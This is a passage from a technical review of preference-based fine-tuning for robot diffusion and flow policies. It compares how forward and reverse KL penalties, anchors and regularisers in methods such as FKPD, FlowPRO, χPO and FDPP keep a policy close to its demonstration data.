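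The second departure is that Shan and colleagues move the anchor inside the sigmoid and subtract a constant bias $b$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FKPD}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(-\beta\,[\,e^w-e^l+\mu\,\bar e-b\,]\big)\right].$$

(Their printed formula lacks the logarithm, but their text refers to a log-sigmoid.) They say this only makes $\mu$ easier to choose, because the preference term and the anchor have similar scales. They also say the anchor stays close enough to zero to leave the Bradley–Terry model accurate. The bias is supposed to keep the sigmoid in its linear range.

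### What the move into the sigmoid changes

The gradient now weights the anchor and the preference pair by the same factor, $\operatorname{sigmoid}(\beta[e^w-e^l+\mu\bar e-b])$. If the policy ranks a pair correctly by a wide enough margin, this factor shrinks and the anchor weakens along with the preference term. If the anchor were outside the sigmoid, it would keep its full strength.

The opposite case is probably more common. Shan and colleagues use $\beta=500$ and $b=0$ on every task. If the average error on the dataset is 0.05 and $\mu=1$, the sigmoid's argument is −25 for a pair with equal errors, and the pair's weight is almost 1. The log-sigmoid is almost a straight line there, so every pair counts equally and the loss is close to $\beta(e^w-e^l+\mu\bar e)$.

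Their own tests on Door Open, a simulated door-opening task, are consistent with this reading. With $b=-0.25$, any pair with equal errors has an argument below −125, well inside the linear range. The policy still succeeded in 80.0% of runs, compared with 84.3% at $b=0$. Success also stayed between 79% and 84% when $\beta$ was changed from 10 to 5,000. In the linear range, $\beta$ only rescales the gradient, and their optimiser, Adam, largely cancels that effect.

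If the loss is nearly linear, the anchor does something its name doesn't suggest. The preference pairs consist of segments drawn uniformly from the same dataset, and one segment in each pair wins. The average error on the dataset is therefore the mean of the average errors on winners and losers. Substituting this into the linear loss gives, on average,

$$\Big(1+\frac{\mu}{2}\Big)e^w-\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{2}\Big)e^l .$$

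Five of the six manipulation tasks in the paper's main comparison use $\mu=1$, which gives winners a weight of 1.5 and losers −0.5. All the locomotion tasks use $\mu=2$, which gives losers zero weight, so the loss amounts to cloning the winners. On those tasks FKPD may make little use of the rejected segments, except in pairs with a gap large enough to leave the linear range. Fine-tuning the same diffusion policy on the winners alone would test this, but the ablation doesn't include that control.

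### The ablation

Shan and colleagues compared FKPD with two other losses. RKPD, which is Diffusion-DPO applied to the policy, subtracts the reference policy's errors inside the sigmoid and has no anchor. NRPD uses neither reference errors nor an anchor. They tested the losses on three tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and three from D4RL, in which a simulated body has to walk, hop or run.

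The measure is the improvement factor $(U_1-U_0)/U_0$, where $U_0$ is the success rate or average return before preference training and $U_1$ is the same quantity afterwards. A factor of −100% means that the success rate or return fell to zero. The table gives means and standard errors over three random seeds, in percent.

| Task | NRPD (no penalty) | RKPD (implicit reverse KL) | FKPD (explicit forward KL) |
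|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | −42.1 ± 25.6 | 21.7 ± 8.8 | 40.0 ± 3.5 |
| Drawer Open | −73.7 ± 24.5 | 6.9 ± 3.4 | 47.2 ± 3.7 |
| Button Press | −100.0 ± 0.0 | 60.9 ± 21.0 | 58.6 ± 21.6 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | −95.1 ± 6.8 | −88.7 ± 11.9 | 75.4 ± 5.0 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | −98.4 ± 1.0 | −33.9 ± 17.9 | 64.8 ± 12.5 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | −100.6 ± 9.4 | −45.3 ± 54.3 | 14.9 ± 1.2 |

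A relative measure makes gains from a low starting rate look large. FKPD's final success rates were 84.3% on Door Open and 33.3% on Button Press, which implies starting rates of about 60% and 21%. Its relative improvement was larger on Button Press, but it gained 12 percentage points there and 24 on Door Open. RKPD would have ended at about 73% on Door Open and 34% on Button Press.

FKPD clearly outperforms RKPD on Drawer Open, Walker2d and Hopper. Its lead is about two standard errors on Door Open and about one on HalfCheetah, which is weak evidence from three seeds. The two methods tie on Button Press. Shan and colleagues list hyperparameters only for FKPD, so a different $\beta$ might have helped RKPD.

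Shan and colleagues argue that the reference errors in RKPD contain no trainable parameters, so they act like a bias inside the sigmoid and don't control the policy's errors. But on Button Press, RKPD gained 61%, while NRPD, which lacks this bias, failed completely.

Suppose the reference has an error of 0.30 on the winner and 0.10 on the loser, because the winner is a less common movement. At $\beta=500$, NRPD gives the pair a weight of practically 1 until the policy has almost reversed this ranking, and the weight falls to 0.08 only after the gap has changed by 0.205. With the reference errors subtracted, the pair starts with a weight of 0.5, and a change of 0.005 lowers it to 0.08. The implicit penalty therefore limits how far training pushes each pair, though this didn't prevent a collapse on the locomotion tasks.

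### The error curves and the toy example

To explain the results, Shan and colleagues tracked three quantities during training on Drawer Open and Walker2d: the average denoising error on winners, the same error on losers, and the share of pairs in which the winner had the lower error. All three methods ranked more pairs correctly as training went on. Both errors rose sharply with NRPD and noticeably with RKPD, but stayed close to those of the cloned policy with FKPD.

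The curves show likelihood displacement in a control policy and show that the anchor counters it. They are weaker evidence about the direction of the KL penalty, because FKPD directly minimises the quantity on the vertical axis. They also cover only recorded segments, so they don't show what the policies generated instead.

Shan and colleagues do show generated samples in a two-dimensional example. They trained a small diffusion model on a mixture of Gaussians and defined the reward as the position along the diagonal, so points further up and to the right had higher rewards. A script labelled pairs by this reward. After preference training, the forward KL version produced mostly points with fairly high rewards within the original clusters, while the reverse KL version produced many points outside the clusters, with even higher rewards.

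### What each direction does when training computes it exactly

Forward KL is infinite if the fine-tuned policy never takes an action that the reference sometimes takes, so the policy has to keep some probability on everything the reference does. This makes forward KL mass-covering. Reverse KL is mode-seeking because actions the policy never takes add nothing to the penalty.

Under reverse KL, collapse onto one mode incurs a finite penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. In the example of the post, always going left gives a reverse KL of 0.69, because the probability of the remaining route doubles. *TMPO* (2026), which covers preference training for diffusion models, describes such collapse as free of penalty, which is not strictly correct. *TMPO* also uses Pinsker's inequality to show that a small forward KL keeps every mode near its original probability. At a forward KL of 0.01,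 no route's probability can change by more than 0.07. The same inequality holds for reverse KL, so the two directions differ substantially only once the policy has moved far from the original.

Which direction leads to out-of-distribution actions depends on what the policy can represent. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue the opposite of Shan and colleagues in *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets*. They write that forward KL leads the policy to choose actions between two modes in the data, while reverse KL makes it settle on one. They combined a reverse KL penalty with a deterministic policy and outperformed earlier methods on most D4RL locomotion tasks, with the best results on data from a mixture of policies.

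Their argument holds for a policy with a single peak, which can cover both sides of the post only by also covering the post, as the Gaussian in the first section did. *Score Regularized Policy Optimization through Diffusion Behavior* (2023) uses reverse KL for this reason when it trains a deterministic policy, and *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) does the same for a Gaussian one. A diffusion policy can cover both routes and largely avoid the middle. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) notes that with such expressive models the direction may matter less, though performance can still differ.

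The terms "forward KL" and "reverse KL" cause confusion. Cai and colleagues point out that the paper on CDC, an earlier method, calls its penalty reverse KL although the formula is forward KL.

Textbook theory gives little support to Shan and colleagues' explanation when the policy can represent several modes. In the first section's comparison, the penalty for hitting the post in 1% of runs was about eight times as large under reverse KL as under forward KL. Forward KL increases only because the crashes take probability away from the two good routes.

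The difference grows when a fitted reward is wrong. Suppose the reward rates hitting the post 0.2 above every other action and rates the others equally. The table shows how often the best policy hits the post under each exact penalty.

| Weight of the penalty | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 7 in a million | 50% |
| 0.05 | 55 in a million | 75% |
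| 0.01 | 99.8% | 95% |

The forward KL column follows from the formula for $\pi^*$ above. Once the overrated action's lead $\Delta r$ exceeds $\mu$, the policy takes it with probability about $1-\mu/\Delta r$, however rare it was in the reference. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which analyses how reinforcement learning narrows the strategies of language models, also finds forward KL vulnerable to excessive rewards.

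In Shan and colleagues' toy example, the stated forward KL objective has no maximum. The reward grows without limit along the diagonal. A policy could move 1% of its samples a thousand units out, gaining about 10 in average reward and incurring a penalty of only $0.01\mu$. It could always gain more by moving them further.

Exact reverse KL does have a solution there, in which each Gaussian keeps its width and moves along the diagonal by $\sigma^2/\beta$, where $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. For $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, each Gaussian moves five standard deviations, so at a small $\beta$ even this solution would leave the clusters. FKPD's good result in the toy example comes from the loss actually used, since its stated objective can't produce it. That loss raises the likelihood of recorded points and never maximises a reward on the policy's own samples.

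### Separating direction from explicitness

The anchor works because probabilities sum to 1. If the policy stays likely to produce the recorded actions, in the same proportions as the data, little probability remains for anything else. To keep it that way, the loss needs a term that depends on the absolute probability of the recorded actions, which DPO's margin lacks.

Deriving DPO from forward KL instead of reverse KL would still not stop the policy from shifting probability to unseen actions. The loss would depend on the difference between the loser's and the winner's values of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. In the three-action example, the reference gave the winner and the loser 0.45 each and the unseen action 0.10. Policy A, with probabilities of 0.81, 0.09 and 0.10, has a difference of $5-0.56=4.44$. A policy with probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85 has almost the same loss, with a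 difference of $9-4.5=4.5$, but takes the unseen action in 85% of runs. Song and colleagues also prove that without global coverage, DPO's forward KL can be vacuously large, like its reverse KL.

The ablation has filled two of four possible cells:

| | Implicit in the preference loss | Explicit term |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | RKPD | missing |
| Forward KL | missing | FKPD |

The missing experiment that matters most is the explicit reverse KL. It would use the same cloned diffusion policy, pairs and preference loss as FKPD, and replace only the anchor. The two penalties can even have the same formula. For two diffusion policies with equal noise variances, the KL between their denoising chains is a sum over steps of

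$$w_k\left\|\epsilon_\theta(a^k,k,s)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(a^k,k,s)\right\|^2,$$

with the weights $w_k$ from the likelihood bound. For forward KL, the noisy chunks $a^k$ come from the reference policy's chains, and noised dataset actions can approximate them. For reverse KL they come from chains that the fine-tuned policy generates in recorded states, and the gradient has to account for the fact that changing the policy changes which chunks it visits.

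Some offline reinforcement learning methods already use explicit penalties. *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalises the KL along the denoising path. *Diffusion Policies creating a Trust Region for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates the gradient of a reverse KL from two diffusion models, one trained on the data and the other on the new policy's actions. FDPP also has an explicit reverse KL, but it maximises a learned reward, so comparing it with FKPD would also change the preference stage.

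A fair test would keep both penalties outside the sigmoid, vary their weights, and compare policies that rank held-out pairs equally well. It would also have to measure both forward and reverse KL. *ARMOR* (2026) found that when language models were trained with a reverse KL penalty, a larger $\beta$ drastically reduced the reverse KL, while the forward KL fell much more slowly. A reverse KL penalty could therefore look worse than it is when measured only on recorded segments, as in the error curves above.

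If an explicit reverse KL penalty performed as well as FKPD, the ablation result would be due to making the penalty explicit. If it still did worse than FKPD on several tasks with more seeds, that would mean the direction of the penalty matters.

For language models, Song and colleagues' HyPO adds an explicit reverse KL penalty to DPO without changing the KL's direction. Its advantage over DPO extended beyond summarisation to the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, where DPO lowered the score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. An explicit penalty can therefore help without a change of direction, though HyPO's penalty also differs from DPO's in using fresh samples.

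Comparisons of explicit KL penalties have favored different directions. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for mathematical reasoning in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept the outputs too random. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL did significantly better, and attributes this to its reference, a heuristic modification of the current policy that wasn't worth imitating closely. So the better direction may depend on how good the reference is. The policy that collected FKPD's manipulation data succeeded only about half the time.

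### The case for reverse KL in image generation

In *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) recommend the opposite change. They argue that Diffusion-DPO minimises a forward KL and should minimise a reverse KL instead. Shan and colleagues describe the same algorithm as a reverse KL method. Both descriptions are defensible because they refer to different divergences. Shan and colleagues mean the penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which defines the best policy $\pi^*$. Li and colleagues describe how training approaches $\pi^*$. They prove that, with many samples from the reference per prompt, the gradient of Diffusion-DPO equals the gradient of a forward KL from the preference-optimal distribution to a rescaled version of the model.

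Forward KL can erode or preserve a model's old behaviour, depending on the target. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses why supervised fine-tuning, which minimises a forward KL, can make a model forget more than reinforcement learning with reverse KL does. Forward KL to a new target spreads the model's probability over that target and takes it from what the model knew before, while reverse KL can shift a nearby mode and leave the old one unchanged. FKPD's forward KL has the old data as its target, so covering the target preserves old behaviour.

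DMPO, the method of Li and colleagues, keeps Diffusion-DPO's margin $m$ between winner and loser but changes the loss. It treats $\operatorname{sigmoid}(m)$ as the model's probability of preferring the winner, and minimises the reverse KL from that probability to a target of $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a small constant. The derivative of the loss is

$$\operatorname{sigmoid}(m)\,\operatorname{sigmoid}(-m)\,(m-m^*),\qquad m^*=\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

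At $\alpha=0.01$, training stops at a margin of 4.6. For a pair that the model ranks wrongly by 4, the derivative has magnitude 0.15, compared with 0.98 for DPO. DMPO therefore puts little weight on pairs that the model gets badly wrong and trains mostly on those it is closer to ranking correctly.

In a two-dimensional test, the preferred points came from two Gaussians in a ratio of 6 to 4, and the rejected points came from a third. Diffusion-DPO moved samples away from the rejected region but spread them fairly evenly. DMPO concentrated its samples on the larger preferred cluster.

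Li and colleagues trained three versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on real images. DMPO beat Diffusion-DPO with all three versions on PickScore, an automatic estimate of human preference. On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, DMPO scored 0.2165 to Diffusion-DPO's 0.2106 with the oldest model, but its lead was smaller with the two newer ones (0.2264 to 0.2256 and 0.2294 to 0.2281). Human judges also preferred DMPO's images.

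This evidence is also confounded, because when the judges always agree, DMPO has a target margin of 4.6 while DPO without label smoothing has no finite target. Label smoothing, which assumes that a share $\alpha$ of the judgements are wrong, would give DPO the same target margin as DMPO, so comparing the two would isolate the effect of the KL penalty's direction.

DMPO also does not fix likelihood displacement. Its loss still depends only on the margin, so the errors on the winner and loser can rise together. Concentrating samples on the larger cluster is desirable if the aim is one good image per prompt, but in a robot policy it would mean losing a valid way of doing the task.

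### What forward KL preserves that people reject

Forward KL keeps probability on every mode in its target, including those that the judges dislike. Suppose the demonstrations go left and right equally often, and the judges' reward for passing on the right is 1 higher than for passing on the left. With a KL weight of 0.1, the best policy goes left about once in 22,000 runs under exact reverse KL and about once in 21 under exact forward KL. As the reward gap grows, the probability of going left falls exponentially under reverse KL, but only roughly in inverse proportion to the gap under forward KL.

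An anchor on the whole dataset has the same effect. It trains the policy to stay good at reproducing clumsy passes and failed attempts, while the preference term trains it to avoid them. A smaller $\mu$ reduces this conflict but also weakens the protection against unfamiliar actions. Shan and colleagues used $\mu = 0.1$ instead of 1 on one manipulation task, Plate Slide. On Door Open, lowering $\mu$ from 1 to 0.75 cut average success from 84.3% to 77.7% and raised the standard error from 2.1 to 13.6 points. Raising $\mu$ to 1.25 also reduced average success, to 76.7%.

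Anchoring only on winners would remove the pull towards rejected behaviour, but a segment can narrowly lose a comparison and still show a good route. If people slightly prefer passing on the right and most left-hand passes lose for that reason, anchoring on winners would gradually erase the left-hand route, which the robot may need when something blocks the right.

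## What other constraints hold a policy near its data?

FKPD's anchor keeps the recorded actions likely by cloning the whole dataset, including the behaviour that people reject. Other methods limit the policy in different ways, and we can test them on two policies from an earlier section. The reference gives the winner, the loser and an unseen action probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Policy A ends at 0.81, 0.09 and 0.10, and policy B at 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. DPO gives both policies the same loss. Under a useful constraint, A should score better than B, and ideally the reference should too.

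### Pulling each implicit reward towards zero

FlowPRO takes its main constraint from PRO, a method for language models that Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, derive by splitting the DPO loss in two. For a single pair with margin $d=\hat r^w-\hat r^l$, the split is

$$-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}(d) = -\frac{d}{2}+\log\!\left(2\cosh\frac{d}{2}\right).$$

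The first term pushes the winner's implicit reward up and the loser's down with constant force. The second term is smallest when the two implicit rewards are equal. It does not depend on which action won, so it needs no labels and could cover every pair of actions, but DPO computes it only on labelled pairs. Guo and colleagues prove that if the second term covers all actions and the loss has a minimum, the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ takes the same value $C$ on every unseen action. The ratio is above $C$ for actions that win more often than they lose, and below $C$ for actions that lose more often. Policy A fits this pattern with $C=1$. Policy B does not, because its ratio is 9 for the unseen action and 0.2 for the winner.

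Comparing every pair of actions is infeasible, so one method treats all unseen actions as a single action, the hyper-response $\mathcal{H}$. Its probability is one minus the total probability of the recorded actions, so computing it requires no new samples. For pairwise data, one version of the method amounts to DPO with extra labels that declare every recorded action tied with the hyper-response.

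Wu and colleagues carry this over to flow policies, set the hyper-response's implicit reward to zero, and obtain

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}(\hat r^w-\hat r^l)+\log\!\left(2\cosh\frac{\hat r^w}{2}\right)+\log\!\left(2\cosh\frac{\hat r^l}{2}\right)\right].$$

The last two terms are the proximal regulariser. With β = 1, this loss is 1.83 for policy A, 2.08 for the reference and 3.02 for policy B, which is the right order.

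The regulariser also gives the margin a finite target when the judges always agree. The loss is then lowest when the implicit rewards are +0.76 for the winner and −0.76 for the loser, a margin of about 1.5. A flow policy may be unable to reach +0.76 because its error on the winner cannot fall below zero. With FlowPRO's β of 3.5 and a reference error of 0.10 on both chunks, the winner's implicit reward can't exceed 0.175. The loser's error then settles at about 0.68, nearly seven times the reference's, so the regulariser limits this error but still allows the policy to fit the loser very badly.

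The regulariser adds negligible computation, because the loss already contains both implicit rewards. However, it penalises a better fit to the winner as much as a worse one. FlowPRO also makes the latest policy the new reference in each of its three rounds, so the regulariser limits the change within a round, but the total change can grow from round to round.

The evidence for PRO comes from text. When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on pairs of chat answers, DPO's answers grew much longer and worse during training, while PRO's stayed stable. In another test, they labelled single answers as good or bad and discarded 99% of the good ones. Raising β by a factor of 10 or 100 did not make training work, but raising a separate weight on the regulariser from 2.5 to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%, compared with 53.4% on the full dataset. This suggests that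 the strength of the constraint is worth tuning separately from β.

### Demonstrations as pairs of identical actions

Demonstrations have no loser, but FlowPRO can pass them through the same loss by using the recorded chunk as both winner and loser. The gradient of the preference term is

$$-\operatorname{sigmoid}(\hat r^l-\hat r^w)\left(\nabla_\theta\hat r^w-\nabla_\theta\hat r^l\right).$$

If the two chunks are identical, their implicit rewards and gradients are the same, so the bracket is zero. The sigmoid is 0.5 but multiplies this zero, so only the regulariser contributes to the gradient. Its two equal terms add up to $\tanh(\hat r/2)\,\nabla_\theta\hat r$, which is zero when the policy fits the chunk exactly as well as the reference does.

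The cancellation requires both copies to use the same noise $z$ and flow time $u$. If the code draws them separately for each copy, the two errors differ, and the preference term adds a small penalty on how much the implicit reward varies between draws.

FlowPRO's full loss is one third of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}}$ plus the flow-matching error on the winner, with weight 1. For an identical pair, the total gradient is therefore

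$$\left[1-\frac{\beta}{6}\tanh\frac{\hat r}{2}\right]\nabla_\theta\,\ell_\theta .$$

At β = 3.5, the bracket lies between 0.42 and 1.58. Demonstrations always produce a cloning step, which is weaker when the policy fits the chunk better than the reference does and stronger when the policy fits the chunk worse. Wu and colleagues give a condition for cloning to dominate that includes only one of the two copies, so it is too lenient by a factor of two. Their own settings also meet the stricter condition that includes both.

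### What disappears with the hyper-response

The hyper-response's implicit reward is β times the log ratio of its total probability under the policy to that under the reference. Wu and colleagues drop this term because two exact points have probability zero under any continuous density. The hyper-response, which covers everything else, then has probability 1 under both policies, so the log ratio is 0. They conclude that the remaining loss is exact.

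The calculation is correct, but PRO's guarantee no longer holds once the term vanishes. PRO protects a language model by fixing the total probability of unseen answers relative to the reference. In a continuous space that total is always 1, whether the arm passes the post or hits it, so fixing it doesn't rule out any policy.

The example shows the difference if its three actions stand for regions, such as wide passes, narrow passes and collisions. Under policy B, the unseen region has an implicit reward of 2.20 at β = 1. The regulariser for policy B is 4.93 with this value and 2.91 if zero replaces it. For policy A it is 1.72 either way, so the simplified version still favours A, but by a smaller margin.

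Density at a recorded point is also a poor measure of how many samples land near it. A chunk in FlowPRO has about 1,000 numbers. If the policy's samples form a Gaussian centered on a recorded chunk, making the Gaussian 0.07% narrower in every direction roughly doubles the density at the chunk. Half of the samples could then go elsewhere without lowering the chunk's density below its original value.

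In practice the method has more protection than this, because it measures the flow-matching error instead of the density. Early in the flow, the ideal velocity points towards the average of all destinations. A policy that sends half its samples elsewhere therefore has a larger error on the recorded chunk, which the regulariser penalises. The proof about points of measure zero does not cover this effect, which comes from using the flow-matching error in place of the likelihood.

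### Cloning only the winners

The proximal regulariser doesn't actively pull the policy towards the winner, which is why FlowPRO adds the flow-matching error on winners. This resembles FKPD's anchor, but it treats losers differently. When the preference loss is nearly linear, FKPD's anchor weakens the push away from losers and removes it at $\mu=2$. In terms of the errors $e^w$ and $e^l$ on winner and loser, an anchor of weight $\mu$ on winners alone gives

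$$(1+\mu)\,e^w-e^l ,$$

which pushes the loser away with full weight at every $\mu$. A winner-only anchor therefore keeps winners likely but puts no limit on the loser's error. Wu and colleagues observed this when they combined DPO with winner-only cloning. The winner's implicit reward stayed high, while the loser's kept falling.

Winner-only cloning also gradually changes which modes the policy keeps. Suppose the recordings pass the post on the left and right equally often, and judges prefer the right in 90% of mixed pairs. Half of all random pairs contain two passes on the same side, where this preference has no effect, so 30% of the winners still go left. If the policy cloned those winners perfectly, and its new runs supplied the next pairs, the left share would fall to 13% after the second round and 4% after the third.

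FlowPRO's version is milder, because its original demonstrations also count as winners and make up 15% to 20% of each training batch. It excludes from cloning only the behaviour that an operator stopped and corrected. This works because the losers are mistakes. If they were just less popular routes, excluding them would gradually remove valid ways of doing the task.

### Giving the loser less weight

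Hejna and colleagues use a simpler device in Contrastive Preference Learning. They multiply the rejected segment's score by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\sum_t\gamma^t\beta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)-\lambda\sum_t\gamma^t\beta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)\right)\right].$$

If both log-probabilities now fall by the same amount, the loss rises, because the winner's fall counts in full and the loser's only in part. This requires choosing one extra number.

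With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, policy A raises the margin by 1.39 over the reference, and policy B raises it by 0.29. The loss is lower for A than for B, as it should be, but it is also lower for B than for the reference. In general, when the log-probabilities of both winner and loser fall, the loss still improves if the loser's falls by more than $1/\lambda$ times as much as the winner's. At $\lambda=0.25$, the loser's would have to fall more than four times as far, and B's margin is 0.66 below the reference's. Luu and colleagues also give losers a quarter of the weight, which is the safer choice in this example. At $\lambda=0$, the rejected segment has no effect, and the loss becomes a weighted form of cloning the winners.

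With $\lambda<1$, the loss also depends on the units of the actions. Switching positions from metres to centimetres lowers the log density of a 112-number chunk by 516. In ordinary DPO this change cancels between winner and loser. At $\lambda=0.5$ and β = 0.1, the switch lowers every margin by 26, enough to push most pairs into the linear range of the loss. Luu and colleagues use log ratios to a reference policy, which avoid this problem because a change of units cancels within each ratio.

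The gradient for a pair of identical actions also does not cancel, unlike in FlowPRO. The remaining gradient is scaled by $1-\lambda$ and pushes the policy towards cloning the action.

### Penalties that grow faster than KL

Instead of adding a term to DPO, one can start from a different divergence. An f-divergence averages some convex function $f$ of the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference's actions. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found a general formula for the reward under which a policy is optimal, which Huang and colleagues restate as

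$$r(s,a)=\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right)+Z(s).$$

$Z(s)$ is again the same for all actions in a state, so it cancels between the winning and losing actions. Choosing $f(x)=x\log x$ gives reverse KL and ordinary DPO, while $f(x)=-\log x$ gives the forward KL version of the loss.

The χ² divergence has $f(x)=\tfrac12(x-1)^2$, which grows much faster when an action becomes far more common than it was. But the formula requires $f'$ to be infinite at zero, so that the best policy never drops an action completely, and χ² does not meet that condition. Huang and colleagues therefore add reverse KL to it. In their method, χPO, the implicit reward becomes

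$$\hat r_\theta=\beta\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right],$$

and the rest of the DPO loss stays the same, except that they clip the margin. Their guarantee holds for any positive weight on the KL part up to 1, so that part mainly makes the formula valid.

The table shows the exact penalties applied to two separate problems. In the first, a faulty reward scores hitting the post 0.2 higher than anything else, and the reference hits it once in a million runs. In the second, a good route really is worth 0.2 more than the alternative, and the reference takes it in 5% of runs.

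| β | Hits the post, reverse KL | Hits the post, χ² + KL | Takes the good route, reverse KL | Takes the good route, χ² + KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 in a million | 2 in a million | 28% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 55 in a million | 4 in a million | 74% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 18 in a million | practically 100% | 80% |

The combined penalty is stricter at the same β, so comparing entries in the same row overstates its advantage. It is fairer to compare settings where the policy takes the good route about equally often. With reverse KL at β = 0.05, the policy takes that route in 74% of runs and hits the post 55 times in a million. With the combined penalty at β = 0.01, it takes the route in 80% of runs and hits the post 18 times in a million. More importantly, the combined penalty has no sudden collapse at small β, so a poor choice of β does less damage.

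Huang and colleagues also prove that the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match, not on how well they cover every possible policy. They measure coverage as the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over that policy's actions. This average is 20 for a policy that always takes the 5% route and 10 for one that always takes a 10% route, so matching the second policy would need about half as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

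The proof relies heavily on the assumption that implicit rewards differ by no more than a fixed amount between any two actions, including actions outside the data. At β = 1, χPO gives policy A a lower loss than policy B, but a third policy, with probabilities of 0.09, 0.0025 and 0.9075, has almost the same loss as A. Its implicit rewards span 16.5, compared with 3.8 for A, so a suitable bound would exclude it. Clipping during training only affects the margins of recorded pairs, so it does not constrain the unseen action.

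Huang and colleagues developed χPO for language models. FKPD, RoDiF, FlowPRO and FDPP use other penalties, so their results don't show how χPO would behave on a robot. One likely difficulty is that χPO needs the probability ratio as well as its logarithm. Diffusion and flow policies give only a rough estimate of the log ratio, and an estimate that is too high by 3 makes the ratio too high by a factor of about 20.

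### An explicit reverse KL on the policy's own actions

Unlike the preference losses above, which all evaluate the policy on recorded actions, *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) evaluates it on the actions it generates. For each task, a person compares 1,024 pairs of single states from the policy's own runs, and a network learns a reward from these comparisons. PPO then fine-tunes the diffusion policy on this reward in simulation.

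The reward covers only the new preference and leaves out the original task, so the penalty has to preserve the policy's ability to do the task at all. The KL between final actions is intractable, and Chen and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that adds up the denoising steps:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{a^k\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\|\mu_\theta(a^k,k,s)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(a^k,k,s)\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right].$$

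Here $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the means of the two policies' denoising steps. (The paper's printed objective adds the penalty to a quantity that training maximises, which would encourage drift. The stated purpose requires a minus sign.)

This penalty penalizes policy B for the unseen action in the nine runs out of ten in which it takes that action. It also applies in the states that the fine-tuned policy reaches, which a penalty on recorded states cannot do. But it penalizes changes in denoising even when they don't change how often the policy takes each action. In the earlier example, the policy goes left as often as before but mostly by one denoising chain instead of two, so the true KL is zero while the bound is 0.18.

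Chen and colleagues tested three preferences. In Push-T, the robot's end-effector, the part that pushes the block, had to stay out of a corner of the workspace. In a block-stacking task, people preferred a smaller horizontal distance between the two blocks in one case and a smaller angle between them in the other.

| Preference | Measure | Before | After | Task success before | Task success after |
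|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the corner | runs that stay out | 0% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Centre the blocks | final distance | 3.91 cm | 0.94 cm | 88% | 92% |
| Align the blocks | final angle | 33.0° | 21.2° | 88% | 96% |

The paper describes the first row as the share of runs that enter the corner, but its claim of success makes sense only if the figures are the share that stay out. Avoiding the corner lowered the policy's success rate somewhat and lengthened the average run from 58 to 120 steps. In stacking, the preferences were consistent with the task, and the success rate rose.

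They also varied the weight of the penalty. In Push-T, a large weight left the policy almost unchanged, while a small one significantly reduced task success as the policy fitted the reward and lost the original skill. The effect was less regular in the stacking tasks. In the text, they compare large and small weights but report no run without the penalty, so the results support tuning the weight but do not measure the penalty's overall effect.

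FDPP's drawback is that it needs new runs throughout training. Each action chunk also takes 50 denoising steps, and the penalty requires the reference policy's prediction at every step. This is practical in simulation, but a physical robot would also have to carry out the policy's mistakes before the reward could be used to correct them.

### Leaving the policy frozen

*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids damaging the policy by not training it further. It freezes the VLA π0.5 after cloning and steers its sampling with a separate preference model. The training pairs for this model come from human interventions. When an operator takes over, the next ten human actions count as the winner, and the loser is a chunk that the frozen policy generates from the same state.

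The preference model gives each chunk a score $F(s,a)$. For this score, the ideal policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{F/\beta}/Z$, the same formula as in DPO. The sampler only approximates it. At each flow step it estimates the finished action by extending the current velocity in a straight line:

$$\hat a=a^u+(1-u)\,v_\theta(a^u,u,s).$$

It then adds the gradient of the score at that estimate to the frozen velocity:

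$$a^{u+1/N}=a^u+\frac1N\left[v_\theta(a^u,u,s)+\kappa\,\nabla_{\hat a}F(s,\hat a)\right].$$

The guidance weight $\kappa$ sets the strength, and $\kappa=0$ restores the original policy exactly.

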